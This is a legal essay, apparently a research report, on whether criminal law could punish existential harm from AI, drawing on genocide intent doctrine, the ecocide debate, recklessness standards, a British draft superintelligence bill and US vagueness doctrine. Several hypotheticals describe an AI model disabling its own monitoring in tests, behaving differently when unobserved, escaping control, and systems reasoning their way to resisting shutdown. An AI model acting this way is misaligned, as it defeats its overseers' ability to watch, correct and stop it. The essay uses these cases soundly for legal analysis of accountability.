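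The case concerned "clearance operations" by Myanmar's security forces in 2016 and 2017. The judges accepted that at least 10,000 people had died and that more than 700,000 had fled to Bangladesh. They also found that the forces had partly or wholly destroyed about 392 villages, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide to the judgment. The factors they weighed resemble the list from the Akayesu case: other abuses of the same group, whether the forces had singled out Rohingya villages, the rapes and attacks on children, and how systematic the violence was.

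The majority then tested Myanmar's explanation and others against these facts. Soldiers fighting an insurgency have no reason to shoot families who are running away. An aim of expulsion would explain the burned houses, but not shooting at people as they left. Green concludes that these findings, together with the building of new settlements on Rohingya land, made any explanation other than genocide implausible.

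Six judges disagreed. They had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but they thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation. According to Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, all the judges applied the same test, under which genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference but need not be the only intent. For example, an army can want to destroy a people and also want its land. Klamberg proposes that courts ask whether the evidence supports the alternative explanation and whether that explanation rules out an intent to destroy.

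The judgment did not formally change the test. In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Marko Milanovic finds that the Court loosened its earlier definition of intent only a little and still demands "fully conclusive" evidence, which he thinks is in practice the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt. But he also finds that the Court assessed the evidence much more flexibly than before, and he sees some truth in the dissenters' complaint that the majority kept the old rules in form but undermined them in practice. Cohen and Shany object in *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that the new approach makes it hard to tell genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

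The close vote is a warning for a law on existential harm. The judges had a record of several thousand deaths, hundreds of ruined villages and years of hate speech, and they still split nine to six on what it showed about intent. A prosecutor acting in time to prevent an extinction would have no such pattern to present as evidence, because extinction can happen only once.

### Greenawalt's alternative

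Alexander Greenawalt, an American law professor, argued in *Rethinking Genocidal Intent* (1999) that courts ask for too much when they require a wish to destroy the group, and that knowledge should sometimes be enough. Under his proposal, someone who commits one of the listed acts is guilty of genocide if the act forms part of a campaign against members of a protected group and the person knows that the campaign's goal or obvious effect is to destroy the group in whole or in part.

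His case begins with the word "intent", which in many legal systems covers results that a person knows will follow as well as those the person wants. The states that negotiated the Convention kept the word without settling which meaning it had. The narrower reading, which counts only wanted results, also lets off people who seem plainly guilty. A guard who shoots prisoners every day, knowing that the camp exists to exterminate them, would lack intent if he cared only about his wages. That reading makes a verdict depend on private feelings, which leave little evidence and which a careful leader can hide behind some other goal.

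The usual objection to a knowledge standard is that it would dilute the crime. Genocide would start to cover people who had ordinary military or economic aims but knew they were taking part in something that would destroy a group, and the drafters rejected that. Greenawalt's first condition, which requires a campaign against the group, answers much of this objection. If a government flooded a valley for a dam, knowing that the people who live there could not survive as a community elsewhere, its ministers would not be guilty under his rule, because the government had not conducted a campaign against those people.

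A better reply is that the law can already punish the guard. After the Krstić appeal, someone who knowingly helps others commit genocide is guilty of aiding and abetting it, and the verdict accurately records that he helped but did not plan it. Greenawalt could answer that a man who personally shot hundreds of people is more than a helper. Claus Kress, a German scholar who sat as a temporary judge in the Myanmar case, has taken a middle position, in which subordinates must know of the collective plan but need not share its aim.

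On balance, the courts' reading is better for genocide itself, because they can convict the guard on another basis. But that basis is available only if someone higher up wanted the destruction, and AI may cause disasters that nobody wanted.

### Three people who might end the world

Imagine a statute, modelled on the Genocide Convention, that punishes acts committed with intent to destroy humanity.

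The statute would fully cover a cult that believes human life is mostly suffering and ought to end, asks an AI model to design a lethal virus, and then makes and releases it. It doesn't matter that the members think they are being kind, because that is their motive, not their intent. The statute would also cover one person acting alone. The ICC's checklist for genocide requires either a pattern of similar conduct or conduct that "could itself effect such destruction", and releasing a contagious enough virus meets the second alternative even without an army.

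Proof might even be easier than in the genocide cases. The Rwandan and Yugoslav tribunals had to infer defendants' aims from bodies and witness testimony, whereas a person who plans with an AI model writes their aims down. A prosecutor who had the request for a virus that nobody survives would not need to infer intent from a pattern of conduct. The cult could run the model on its own computer and delete the records, or claim that the request was for a novel, but its laboratory would still be evidence of its intent.

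Even this easy case needs careful wording. The Convention's phrase "in whole or in part" would be too broad here, because everyone who commits mass murder intends to destroy part of humanity. But if the definition omitted the phrase, a cult that planned to kill everyone except its own 500 members would have a defence. The drafter would need something like "all or nearly all human beings".

The word "destroy" would also keep its narrow meaning, which covers killing people but not ending their way of life. Deen-Racsmány considers this reading too narrow for disputes between states, since nothing in the text requires it and treaties, unlike criminal statutes, don't have to be construed strictly. Criminal judges have more reason to keep it. Under that reading, the statute would not cover a group that used AI to seize permanent control of the world but meant to keep everyone alive.

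A government that is losing a war is harder to classify. Its scientists offer it an AI system that will probably defeat the enemy, but warn that the system will then probably escape control and kill everyone. The ministers switch it on. The philosopher Antony Duff suggested testing whether people intend a result by asking whether they would count their plan as a failure if that result did not happen. These ministers would count their plan as a success if the enemy surrendered and the system then stopped, so by Duff's test they accept that extinction is likely but do not intend it.

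Klamberg's questions lead to the same conclusion. The evidence supports another explanation, since the government plainly wanted to win. This explanation also rules out a wish for extinction, because the government could not win if it died too. The ministers' lawyers could therefore offer a reasonable alternative, which is enough to defeat an inference of intent under the test that the tribunals and the ICJ use.

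The answer would change if the ministers told the system to win by killing the enemy's whole population. They would then intend that destruction, and it would be genocide against the enemy. Greenawalt's rule might also make them guilty of genocide if they ordered only an attack on the enemy's cities but knew that it would wipe out the nation. It still would not make them responsible in the same way for neutral countries, against which they had no campaign. Nor would it be enough for them to know that the destruction was probable. Judges as flexible about evidence as the majority in the Myanmar case might still convict, but nobody drafting a statute should rely on that.

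The most common case for a law on AI will be a company training a system that its own chief executive says has a one in ten chance of causing a global disaster. The company employs hundreds of people to prevent that disaster, and it goes ahead because it expects a less careful rival to do so if it stops. The courts' reading of intent would not cover the company, for the same reason that omnicide would not. Greenawalt's reading would not cover it either, because nobody there knows that extinction will happen. The most damaging evidence against the company, such as internal warnings and estimates of the danger, is also evidence that its staff hoped to avoid the harm. If the finished system decided by itself to kill people, only the system would have an aim resembling specific intent, and no court can try an AI system.

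A statute that copied genocide's mental element would therefore certainly cover the cult, but it would cover the government only in unusual circumstances. It would never cover the company, which is the kind of actor most proposals to regulate AI address.

### Why keep intent at all

Genocide is known as the "crime of crimes", and one argument for a strict mental element is that a word with that reputation must be used rarely. If a court used one word both for a cult that released a virus and for an engineer who underestimated a risk, either the engineer would be disgraced out of proportion to the fault or the word would lose force. But people who hear that a court found no genocide tend to think nothing terrible happened. In *Croatia v. Serbia* the ICJ found that forces on both sides had killed people in ways that the Convention lists, but both countries' claims failed because neither could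 prove intent. An AI company cleared of omnicide would certainly publicize the ruling, and people could draw the same mistaken conclusion.

The argument from sentencing is weak. The gravest punishments should go to people with the gravest aims, but international courts don't need a special crime to achieve this. The ICC has the same maximum penalties for genocide as for its other crimes, 30 years or, in extreme cases, life. Jelisić, whom the tribunal never convicted of genocide, got 40 years for other crimes, five more than Krstić got for aiding genocide. A legislature that wanted to punish the cult more severely than the company could let judges treat the wish to kill everyone as an aggravating factor.

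A better reason is fair labelling, the principle that the name of an offence should tell the public what the offender did. English law distinguishes murder from causing death by dangerous driving, although both involve a death and both can lead to long prison sentences. The cult and the company have done different things, and a verdict that described them identically would be inaccurate. Accuracy matters especially for a crime against humanity as a whole, because people will be able to read the verdict only if the catastrophe was averted, and they will want to know whether to fear the offender's intentions or carelessness.

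There is also a political reason. Governments agree more readily to outlaw crimes they can't imagine committing. Martin reports that shortly before the Myanmar judgment, the American ambassador to the UN publicly warned the ICJ against lowering the threshold for genocide, arguing that others could later use a weaker standard against the United States and its allies. Countries with large AI industries would find a crime confined to people who want extinction much easier to accept because it would require so little of them.

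These reasons support keeping a crime of specific intent, but only alongside an endangerment offence such as postericide. Legislators could let courts convict of the lesser offence when prosecutors cannot prove intent, as the appeals judges convicted Krstić of aiding genocide. But the lesser offence would have to apply even if no one else intended the harm. Krstić was guilty of aiding genocide because his superiors had meant to commit it. When a government takes a risk in the hope of victory, or a company because it trusts its own safety measures, there may be no superior who intended the harm.

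## Knowledge and recklessness when the risk is uncertain

A company that risks everyone's lives does not intend extinction, so a law that covers it has to base guilt on what its managers knew or ignored. A developer who thinks a new system has a one in ten chance of killing everybody would be guilty under some of the legal standards for this and innocent under others.

### From certainty to foreseeability

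Suppose a contractor blows up a derelict block of flats and kills a squatter. If he did it to kill her, he intended her death. If he only wanted to demolish the building but had just seen her asleep inside, he knew that she would die. If he knew that squatters often slept there and didn't check, he was aware of a substantial likelihood that someone would die. He was probably also reckless, though recklessness also depends on his reasons, and he would have had a good reason if the building was about to fall on a school. If it never occurred to him to check, but any competent contractor would have, he was negligent. Her death could be foreseeable even if he searched every room, because people know that searches sometimes miss someone.

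Article 30, the Rome Statute's general rule on mental state, requires "intent and knowledge". A person intends a result only if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The rule therefore covers only the contractor who wanted to kill the squatter and the one who had seen her.

Judges at the International Criminal Court took seven years to agree on what Article 30(2)(b) of the court's statute means. Porro (2017), in *ICC Statute Article 30(2)(b)*, traces the disagreement to the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader. In 2007 the pre-trial judges held that Article 30 included *dolus eventualis*, a civil law term for foreseeing a possible result and accepting it. If the risk was substantial, they would infer acceptance from the decision to go ahead. If the risk was low, the prosecutor would have to show that the suspect had clearly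 or expressly accepted the result. In 2009 the pre-trial judges in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician charged over crimes in the Central African Republic, rejected this and required the result to be almost inevitable.

In the International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Thomas Lubanga Dyilo against his conviction* (2014), the appeals judges set the standard of knowledge under Article 30 at "virtual certainty". They reasoned that the article says "will", not "may" or "could", but that nobody can be absolutely certain about the future. They also criticised the trial judges for using the word "risk" at all. Lubanga still lost his appeal. He and his colleagues had planned to build an army to control the district of Ituri, which need not have been a crime, but in the conditions there it was virtually certain that the army would take in children under 15.

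Article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided", so states can give a new crime a looser standard, but they have rarely done so. Völkerrechtsblog's *Mens Rea and the Proposed Legal Definition of Ecocide* (2021) finds exceptions for military commanders who should have known what their troops were doing, and for recruiters who should have known that a soldier was a child. Civilian superiors are liable for their subordinates' crimes only if they knew of them or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Trial judges at the older tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser standard to killing, accepting recklessness but not gross negligence, according to the Case Matrix Network.

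### Why ecocide has two mental elements

The lawyers who defined ecocide for the Stop Ecocide Foundation wanted another exception to Article 30 of the Rome Statute. Their definition requires only "knowledge" of "a substantial likelihood" of severe damage. They explain in their commentary that Article 30 would not cover people who act despite a high likelihood of disaster, so they propose "recklessness or dolus eventualis" instead. Polluters rarely want to destroy nature, and Van den Heede, in *Ecocide as the Fifth Core Crime in the Rome Statute*, describes the destruction as a by-product.

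The panel worried that this would cover too much, because building houses and railways can also do severe damage. It therefore required the act to be unlawful or wanton, and defined "wanton" as reckless disregard for damage that would be "clearly excessive" compared with the expected social and economic benefits. If the act broke no other law, a prosecutor has to prove two states of mind, one about the damage and one about how it compared with those benefits.

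In *Skeptical Thoughts on the Proposed Crime of “Ecocide” (That Isn’t)*, published on Opinio Juris, Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international criminal law, argues that what the panel proposing the crime calls "knowledge" is really recklessness. The states that drafted the Rome Statute overwhelmingly opposed recklessness as too low a standard for such grave crimes, and Heller suspects that the panel kept the word "knowledge" to reassure them. Heller predicts that "states are not going to be fooled" and thinks the panel should have argued openly for an exception.

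Heller is more troubled by the word "wanton", which apparently requires the defendant to have realised that the damage would outweigh the benefits. Few people who go ahead with a project think that about it, and Heller considers such a realisation nearly impossible to prove. The definition also leaves unclear whether a person is reckless when they know that the damage is substantially likely, or only when they think it more likely than not.

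The panel has a fair answer on "knowledge", since its commentary plainly states its proposed standard and Article 30 allows exceptions. But judges will read the definition first, and a drafter who means awareness of a risk should use those words. On "wanton", panel member Christina Voigt replied that the test applies only to lawful acts, where disregard for excessive damage makes the act criminal. Heller responded in *Ecocide and Anthropocentric Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2021) that in many states most destructive acts are lawful, and that sometimes the government itself does the damage. Van den Heede adds that a company with a permit can say that the state had already studied and approved the damage.

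Heller offered two alternatives. The first drops the benefits test and keeps only awareness of a substantial likelihood. Under the second, the test is whether a reasonable person would have known that the damage was clearly excessive, whatever the defendant thought. Van den Heede doubts that states would accept the second, which amounts to negligence about the benefits. In *A Tale of Two Definitions* (Opinio Juris, 2023), Matthew Gillett proposes the word "wilful", which would cover people who voluntarily assume the risk of harm but not those who genuinely take appropriate and available measures to avoid it.

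For AI, Heller's reasonable-person standard is the best of these. Under the panel's text, a chief executive who sincerely believes that a new model will end poverty has an excuse that a more pessimistic executive who built the same model lacks. Gillett's wording has a similar weakness unless a court reads "appropriate" strictly, because a company can employ hundreds of sincere safety researchers and still face a risk that none of them knows how to remove.

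### One per cent and ten per cent

The standards give very different results when the harm is extinction. Imagine a chief executive who believes that training a particular system carries some chance of killing all 8.3 billion people alive:

expected deaths = probability × people killed

0.01 × 8.3 billion = 83 million

0.10 × 8.3 billion = 830 million

Even the lower figure is roughly the number of people who died in the Second World War. The table shows how an executive who goes ahead would fare under each standard.

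| Standard | Executive believes 1% | Executive believes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Article 30: virtual certainty | Not met | Not met |
| More likely than not | Not met | Not met |
| Knowledge of a substantial likelihood | Probably not met | Doubtful |
| Recklessness in the US Model Penal Code | Arguable; depends on the reasons | Probably met |
| Negligence | Met if a careful developer would have stopped | Very probably met |
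| Foreseeability | Met | Met |

The answer is clearest under Article 30. An executive who puts the chance of extinction at 10% expects that everyone will live in the ordinary course of events, and even a 60% chance would fall well short of virtual certainty.

A "more likely than not" standard would exempt nearly everyone who works on AI, though it seems a sensible compromise and Heller notes that many national systems understand recklessness this way. In a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023, 2,778 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them put the chance at 10% or more, but 10% is still far from half. People at the companies are also a selected group, because an engineer who thought that the next model would probably kill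 everyone would be unlikely to stay and build it.

In *People v. Hall* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court held that a risk can be substantial even when its probability is well below 50%. An off-duty ski lift operator had skied too fast, lost control and killed another skier. Two lower courts refused to send him to trial because death had not been more likely than not. The Supreme Court reversed them, giving the example of a person who puts one bullet in a revolver, points it at someone's head and pulls the trigger, with a one in six chance of killing them.

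Colorado's definition comes from the Model Penal Code, a draft that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have copied in part. It makes a person reckless if they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The court must consider the nature and degree of the risk, the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances the person knew about. Disregarding the risk must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. A surgeon may therefore perform an operation that will probably kill the patient if the patient has no safer chance. The person with the revolver is guilty even though the risk of death is only one in six, because nothing justifies the game.

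The gravity of the harm matters too, as the Colorado court recognised. The expected number of deaths from the single shot is one sixth. For a 1% chance of killing everybody, it is about 500 million times higher, which is a strong argument for calling that risk substantial. A jury might hesitate, because people ordinarily call a 1% chance small, so a legislature that wants to cover such a risk should say so expressly.

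Multiplying the probability of harm by its size cannot be the whole test. A one in 8.3 billion chance of killing everyone comes to one expected death, but nobody can distinguish a probability that small from an unfounded fear. If the size of the harm could make up for any improbability, a prosecutor could charge a physicist because a stranger had written to warn that an experiment would destroy the earth. A statute also needs a minimum probability, or at least a requirement that the danger rest on evidence that competent people take seriously.

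### Benefits against extinction

The ecocide panel's benefits test can be read in two ways when the damage is extinction. On a literal reading, the court compares the damage, if it happens, with the anticipated benefits. Nothing outweighs the death of everyone, so the prosecutor always wins this point and the argument moves to whether the likelihood was substantial. A defence lawyer would object that this reading treats the loss as certain and the gain as uncertain, and that the court should instead discount the damage by its probability.

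Discounting harm by its probability can produce strange results. Suppose our chief executive honestly believes that the new system would quickly end disease and old age. A 1% chance of extinction means 83 million expected deaths. About 62 million people die each year, so such a system would prevent that many deaths in about 16 months. Offsetting a 10% chance would take a little over 13 years. Few people find this hope plausible, but the panel's definition refers to the benefits "anticipated", so a large enough hoped-for benefit can justify almost any risk.

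The calculation is wrong even on its own terms because it leaves out the executive's option to wait. If ten more years of safety research reduced the risk from 10% to 1%, the delay would prevent 747 million expected deaths and cause at most 620 million, even without counting everyone who would be born later if humanity survived. The calculation also leaves out consent. The surgeon's gamble is acceptable because the patient agrees to it, and the 8.3 billion people at risk from AI have not been asked.

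Some ecocide scholars want to drop the balancing test. In *Criminalizing Ecocide*, Hamilton objects that the test does not settle where the line between criminal and lawful damage falls, and that it weighs harm to nature against benefits to people as if people could gain from destruction without being harmed by it. Extinction is the extreme case of Hamilton's point, since the victims and the supposed beneficiaries are the same people. In *Of Ecocide and Misanthropy* (Opinio Juris, 2026), Gillett and Gupta argue that if a human interest can justify any degree of harm, the crime of ecocide sets no absolute limit on what people may destroy.

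The critics' target was Darryl Robinson, a Canadian law professor who makes the best case for keeping some test of this kind. In *Experts must confront challenging aspects of defining ecocide*, he compares two companies. One emits 16 million tonnes of carbon dioxide for trivial purposes, and the other emits 18 million tonnes while meeting an essential need of hundreds of millions of people in the least harmful way it can. A law that looked only at the damage would treat the second company as the worse offender. Robinson also warns that banning every high-impact activity could make the environment worse. If a city had no waste service, for example, millions of residents would dump their own rubbish. Robinson, who had argued for six years for a crime centred on nature, replied in Opinio Juris' *The Improved Ecocide Conversation Begins* (2026) that the disagreement was narrower than the critics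 supposed.

Robinson's argument depends on the fact that people cannot eat, travel or keep warm without doing some damage. It does not carry over to extinction, because nobody needs to risk everyone's death to eat. Comparison with other laws supports the same conclusion. Although we accept some road deaths so that people can drive, we would not accept a car with a small chance of killing the whole population.

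There may be an exception for a developer who claims that the system would prevent extinction from another cause, such as an engineered plague, or that a careless rival would otherwise build it first. A drafter could allow this defence by letting a defendant weigh extinction risk only against other extinction risks, not against profits or cures. But every leading company believes it is more careful than its rivals, so the defence would need evidence that an outsider could check, and the court should judge the claim by what a reasonable person would have concluded.

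### How the British draft avoids the estimate

The reckless offence in ControlAI's draft of the British superintelligence bill concerns the risk of developing a superintelligent system, which the draft defines by its power over the state's authorities. A prosecutor would therefore not have to show that the system would have killed anyone, and nobody would have to estimate the chance of extinction.

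A person acts with "reckless disregard" under the draft if there was a substantial risk that their activities could develop such a system or help someone develop it, and they failed to give that risk due consideration, or went ahead in spite of it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so.

The phrase about due consideration departs from current English law, which generally requires awareness of the risk. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 had set light to newspapers behind a shop, expecting the flames to go out, and caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions for reckless arson because they had not realised that the buildings might burn. ControlAI's draft would convict a developer who had never thought about the danger, but it would be less harsh than the rule the Lords rejected, because it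 compares the accused with someone who has the same knowledge. That comparison would have protected the boys, but it would not protect a company with a thousand engineers and a department for evaluating risks.

The draft then makes the risk easier to prove. It presumes a substantial risk whenever a person's activities have resulted in, or are materially connected with, a material improvement in a listed precursor skill, such as hacking without human direction. If the person also failed to take the required precautions, and that failure was materially connected with the risk, this establishes reckless disregard unless there is evidence to the contrary.

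Suppose an engineer building a programming assistant forgets to filter hacking manuals out of the training data, and the finished model is clearly better at breaking into computers than the last one. Breaking the filtering rule carries only a fine by itself. But the model's improvement raises the presumption of substantial risk and the breach establishes recklessness, so the engineer faces up to life imprisonment even though the prosecutor has proved nothing about what the engineer was thinking.

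European human rights law permits presumptions like these within limits. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), a man collected a trunk at a Paris airport that turned out to contain cannabis, and French law presumed that anyone in possession of smuggled goods was guilty of smuggling them. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this because the French courts had examined the evidence. It said that such presumptions must take account of what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. The British draft would let engineers bring evidence that they were not reckless. It is less clear whether they could dispute the presumption of substantial risk, because the draft mentions contrary evidence only for the breach.

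The presumptions still solve a problem, because experts can measure whether a model has become better at hacking but cannot agree on the chance that it will end the world. Parliament would decide the disputed question once, in advance, and the courts would decide only the measurable one. This works well for an offence punished by fines or a few years in prison. For a life sentence, the prosecutor should have to prove that the accused actually knew of the danger.

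The draft also treats benefits and precautions differently than the ecocide debate does. People who intentionally develop superintelligence cannot defend themselves by showing that they hoped to produce "benefits of any kind". This rule does not apply to the reckless offence, so a defendant charged with recklessness could argue that a reasonable person would have taken a small risk for the sake of a new medicine. Since the draft treats any work designed to improve a precursor skill as intentional, that argument would mainly help people who improved one by accident.

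Under the British draft, a court judging recklessness would have to consider any extra precautions the accused took, but ignore those meant to manage a superintelligent system once it exists. A company that built an excellent containment facility for such a system could not use it in its defence. Under Gillett's "wilful" standard, the same facility might be a complete defence. The British approach is sounder if nobody knows how to contain such a system, as the bill's supporters believe. If someone found a reliable method, courts would still have to ignore it until Parliament amended the law.

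### Proving what the defendant believed

Without a presumption, a prosecutor must prove both how large the risk was and what the defendant thought about it. Disagreement among experts mostly makes the first harder to prove. If one respected scientist testifies that the risk was 20% and another that it was close to zero, a jury can hardly find beyond reasonable doubt that the risk was substantial.

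The reasons experts disagree may help a jury weigh their testimony. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a study published in 2025 and found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. Of all the respondents, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. A prosecutor could ask a defence witness who dismisses the risk whether they have read the arguments for it.

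The defendant's own belief about the risk is a separate matter, and some executives have stated theirs publicly. Several of them signed the 2023 open letter about the risk of extinction from AI. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25%.

Such remarks are weaker evidence than they look. "Really, really badly" could mean mass unemployment or a dictatorship. The estimate also covers the whole world's AI industry over many years, while the charge would concern one company and one model. An executive could believe that AI in general carries a 25% risk and that this model adds almost nothing to it, or even reduces it. The remarks do show that the speaker took the danger seriously, so the defence could not claim that the speaker had never considered it.

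Relying on public estimates would also punish candour. If executives could go to prison for giving a 10% estimate in an interview, they would stop giving estimates, and the public would lose warnings from the people best placed to give them. It would also discourage testing, since a company that never looks for dangerous abilities has no incriminating results. A law based on awareness should therefore treat failing to consider the risk at least as severely as estimating it honestly. The British draft does this, and it would also set up a scheme to protect people who report accidents and unintended results after taking the required precautions.

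Internal evaluations make better evidence than interviews because they concern a particular system on a particular date. Suppose testers report on Monday that a model switched off its own monitoring in three trials out of a hundred, the head of research opens the report on Tuesday, and the company releases the model unchanged on Thursday. This shows that the head of research ignored a warning, even if people disagree about the probability of extinction. Under the British draft, courts would have to consider any failure to act on "warnings, test results, or other indicators of risk". Companies currently decide how much of this evidence exists. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists pre-release safety evidence and a definition of acceptable risk among the gaps in British regulation.

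Warnings from outside a company can also show what a reasonable developer would have considered. In a speech quoted by the House of Lords Library, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, said that AI may never mean us harm, but that "it would be reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm". He was not using "reckless" in its legal sense, but after such a warning a company could not easily argue that nobody had thought the danger worth mentioning.

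An executive might avoid learning whether a model is dangerous, and American courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge in some circumstances. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required that the defendant believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. This standard works for a courier who suspects that a suitcase holds drugs and refuses to open it, but it works badly for AI, because an executive who cancels a test may suspect only a one in twenty chance that the model is dangerous, which is not a high probability. A duty to carry out the test would cover this executive, since cancelling it would be an offence whatever they suspected.

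### When nobody knows the whole story

In a large company, the relevant facts may be spread across teams. One team knows that a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it, another knows that the network the model runs on has a fault, and a third knows that the sales department has promised a customer access on Friday. Together these facts are alarming, even though each is tolerable alone, but no employee knows all three.

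The International Criminal Court would find this especially difficult because it cannot try companies. Van den Heede examines how it could prosecute the people in charge instead. Convicting them of committing a crime through an organization, or of aiding a crime, requires a high level of intent or knowledge. The most realistic route is to hold them responsible as superiors, but prosecutors would have to show that the superior had effective control over the staff concerned and either knew of the crime or consciously disregarded clear information about it. Complex hierarchies and separate departments make both control and knowledge harder to prove.

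American federal courts have sometimes combined what different employees know to decide what a company knows. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals as the law required. The appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank's knowledge was the total of what its employees knew. Later courts have been reluctant to combine several employees' innocent states of mind into one guilty intent. A court might therefore hold that an AI company knew each of the facts that pointed to a danger, but did not consciously disregard the danger if nobody had put those facts together.

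Liability can also spread too widely. Rethinking SLIC's *Who could be held responsible for ecocide under the Rome Statute* warns that the panel's broad definition, combined with the court's unsettled rules on complicity, could reach people whose contributions were minor and remote. In an AI company, these might include a junior programmer who had heard colleagues joke about human extinction. According to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, which summarises a report in The Guardian, one Anthropic employee has put the chance that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity at more than 10%. An employee's opinion is not the company's knowledge, and a law that treated it as such would discourage worried people from working on safety. But if the employee sent that estimate to the board with supporting evidence, the directors could not later say that they had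 no warning.

Financial law deals with the same problem by making particular people responsible for knowing. Since 2002, the chief executives and finance directors of companies listed in the United States have had to certify their companies' accounts personally, and they can go to prison for certifying accounts they know to be false. An AI statute could require one named director to receive every serious test result and sign a written risk assessment before a large training run or a release. If the testers had estimated a 10% risk and the director signed an assessment of 1% without giving a reason, the prosecutor could show a jury both documents and would not need to charge a junior programmer.

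## How precise the definition must be to survive a vagueness challenge

A signed risk assessment is good evidence against a director, but the case could end before a jury sees it. In the United States, the defence lawyers would probably begin by asking the judge to strike down the statute as too vague to enforce. Judges have struck down laws on loitering, sidewalk gatherings and grocery prices as too vague, and a law against causing "existential harm" would be an obvious target.

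### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid the federal government and the states to take anyone's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, American courts have long held that a law breaks this rule if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it lets officials punish whomever they like.

In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an ordinance against wilfully making a noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school session, though the justices called the vagueness question close. Richard Grayned had been fined under the ordinance for his part in a 1969 protest outside an Illinois high school, held after the principal failed to act on Black students' complaints. The justices explained that vague laws trap people who had no warning and leave police, judges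 and juries to make policy case by case. Vague laws also lead cautious people to avoid lawful conduct close to what is forbidden, which is most worrying when that conduct is speech.

The phrase "tends to disturb" troubled the justices, but they accepted it because the Illinois courts had read similar words in a Chicago ordinance to require an imminent threat. The Rockford ordinance therefore presumably covered only noise that disrupted classes or was about to. The prosecution also had to show that the defendant made the noise deliberately and that it caused the disruption. A court could tell when somebody had interrupted a school day because people know what a normal one looks like.

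Police in California stopped or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times in less than two years. They relied on a law that required people who wandered the streets "without apparent reason or business" to identify themselves, which state courts took to mean providing "credible and reliable" identification. The state's lawyers conceded that, depending on the officer, a jogger without papers might satisfy the law by giving a name and address or might have to answer questions about the route. The Supreme Court struck the law down in *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), holding that the more important part of the vagueness doctrine is the requirement that legislatures give police at least minimal guidelines.

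For AI, too, arbitrary enforcement is the greater worry. Companies that can afford to train frontier models can also afford lawyers to warn them about unclear wording. But there are only a few such companies, and prosecutors know who they are. If the statute left "existential harm" undefined, a prosecutor could charge a company that had criticised the government and ignore a rival with an almost identical model.

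The government might reply that nobody can define existential harm more precisely. The justices in *Kolender* noted that the Constitution does not demand impossible standards of clarity, but that California could easily have written a more precise law. Drafters of an AI statute could use the same distinction, because they may be unable to describe the end of human control precisely but can describe the forbidden conduct, such as training a model without testing it.

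### The milder test for business

The village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, required a $150 licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs", with fines of up to $500 a day for violations. The Flipside, a local shop that sold records, jewellery and many pipes, sued. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld the ordinance.

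The justices explained that the Constitution tolerates more vagueness in some laws than in others. Economic regulation faces a less strict test because businesses can be expected to read the law before they act, and can often ask officials what it means. Courts also accept more vagueness in laws that carry civil rather than criminal penalties, and in laws that punish only people who knew what they were doing. They are stricter if a law threatens free speech. The Flipside had displayed books on growing marijuana beside its pipes, so the ordinance plainly covered its conduct, and it could not complain that the ordinance was unclear for somebody else.

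In *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, Rice describes these categories as blunt, and AI statutes show why. California's SB 53 regulates a handful of large companies and carries civil penalties, so it should get the milder test. The American bill to ban superintelligence also regulates businesses, but it would send people to prison, so a court would apply the strict test. Some laws fall in between. The Hoffman Estates ordinance imposed only fines, but the justices thought it might deserve fairly strict review because few shopkeepers want to be known as sellers of drug equipment. A civil finding that a company had endangered the human species would damage its reputation far more. AI companies can also argue that a law restricts their speech, as Elon Musk's xAI has done in several lawsuits.

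### How a "serious potential risk" failed

The most important modern case on vagueness concerned the word "risk". The Armed Career Criminal Act raised the sentence for a felon caught with a gun from at most ten years in prison to at least 15 if he had three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. Congress defined a violent felony to include burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, and any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty to having a gun as a felon. The government argued that his earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun counted as a violent felony under the quoted words, known as the residual clause.

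The Supreme Court's earlier decisions required the judge to picture the "ordinary case" of possessing such a weapon, without considering what Johnson had done with his shotgun. An owner might keep the weapon in a locked cabinet or carry it to a robbery, and the Act offered no way to decide which was ordinary.

The judge then had to imagine what would happen next. In an earlier case about attempted burglary, the majority pictured a homeowner who chases the burglar and ends up in a fight, while the dissenters pictured one who shouts "Who's there?" from a window as the burglar runs away.

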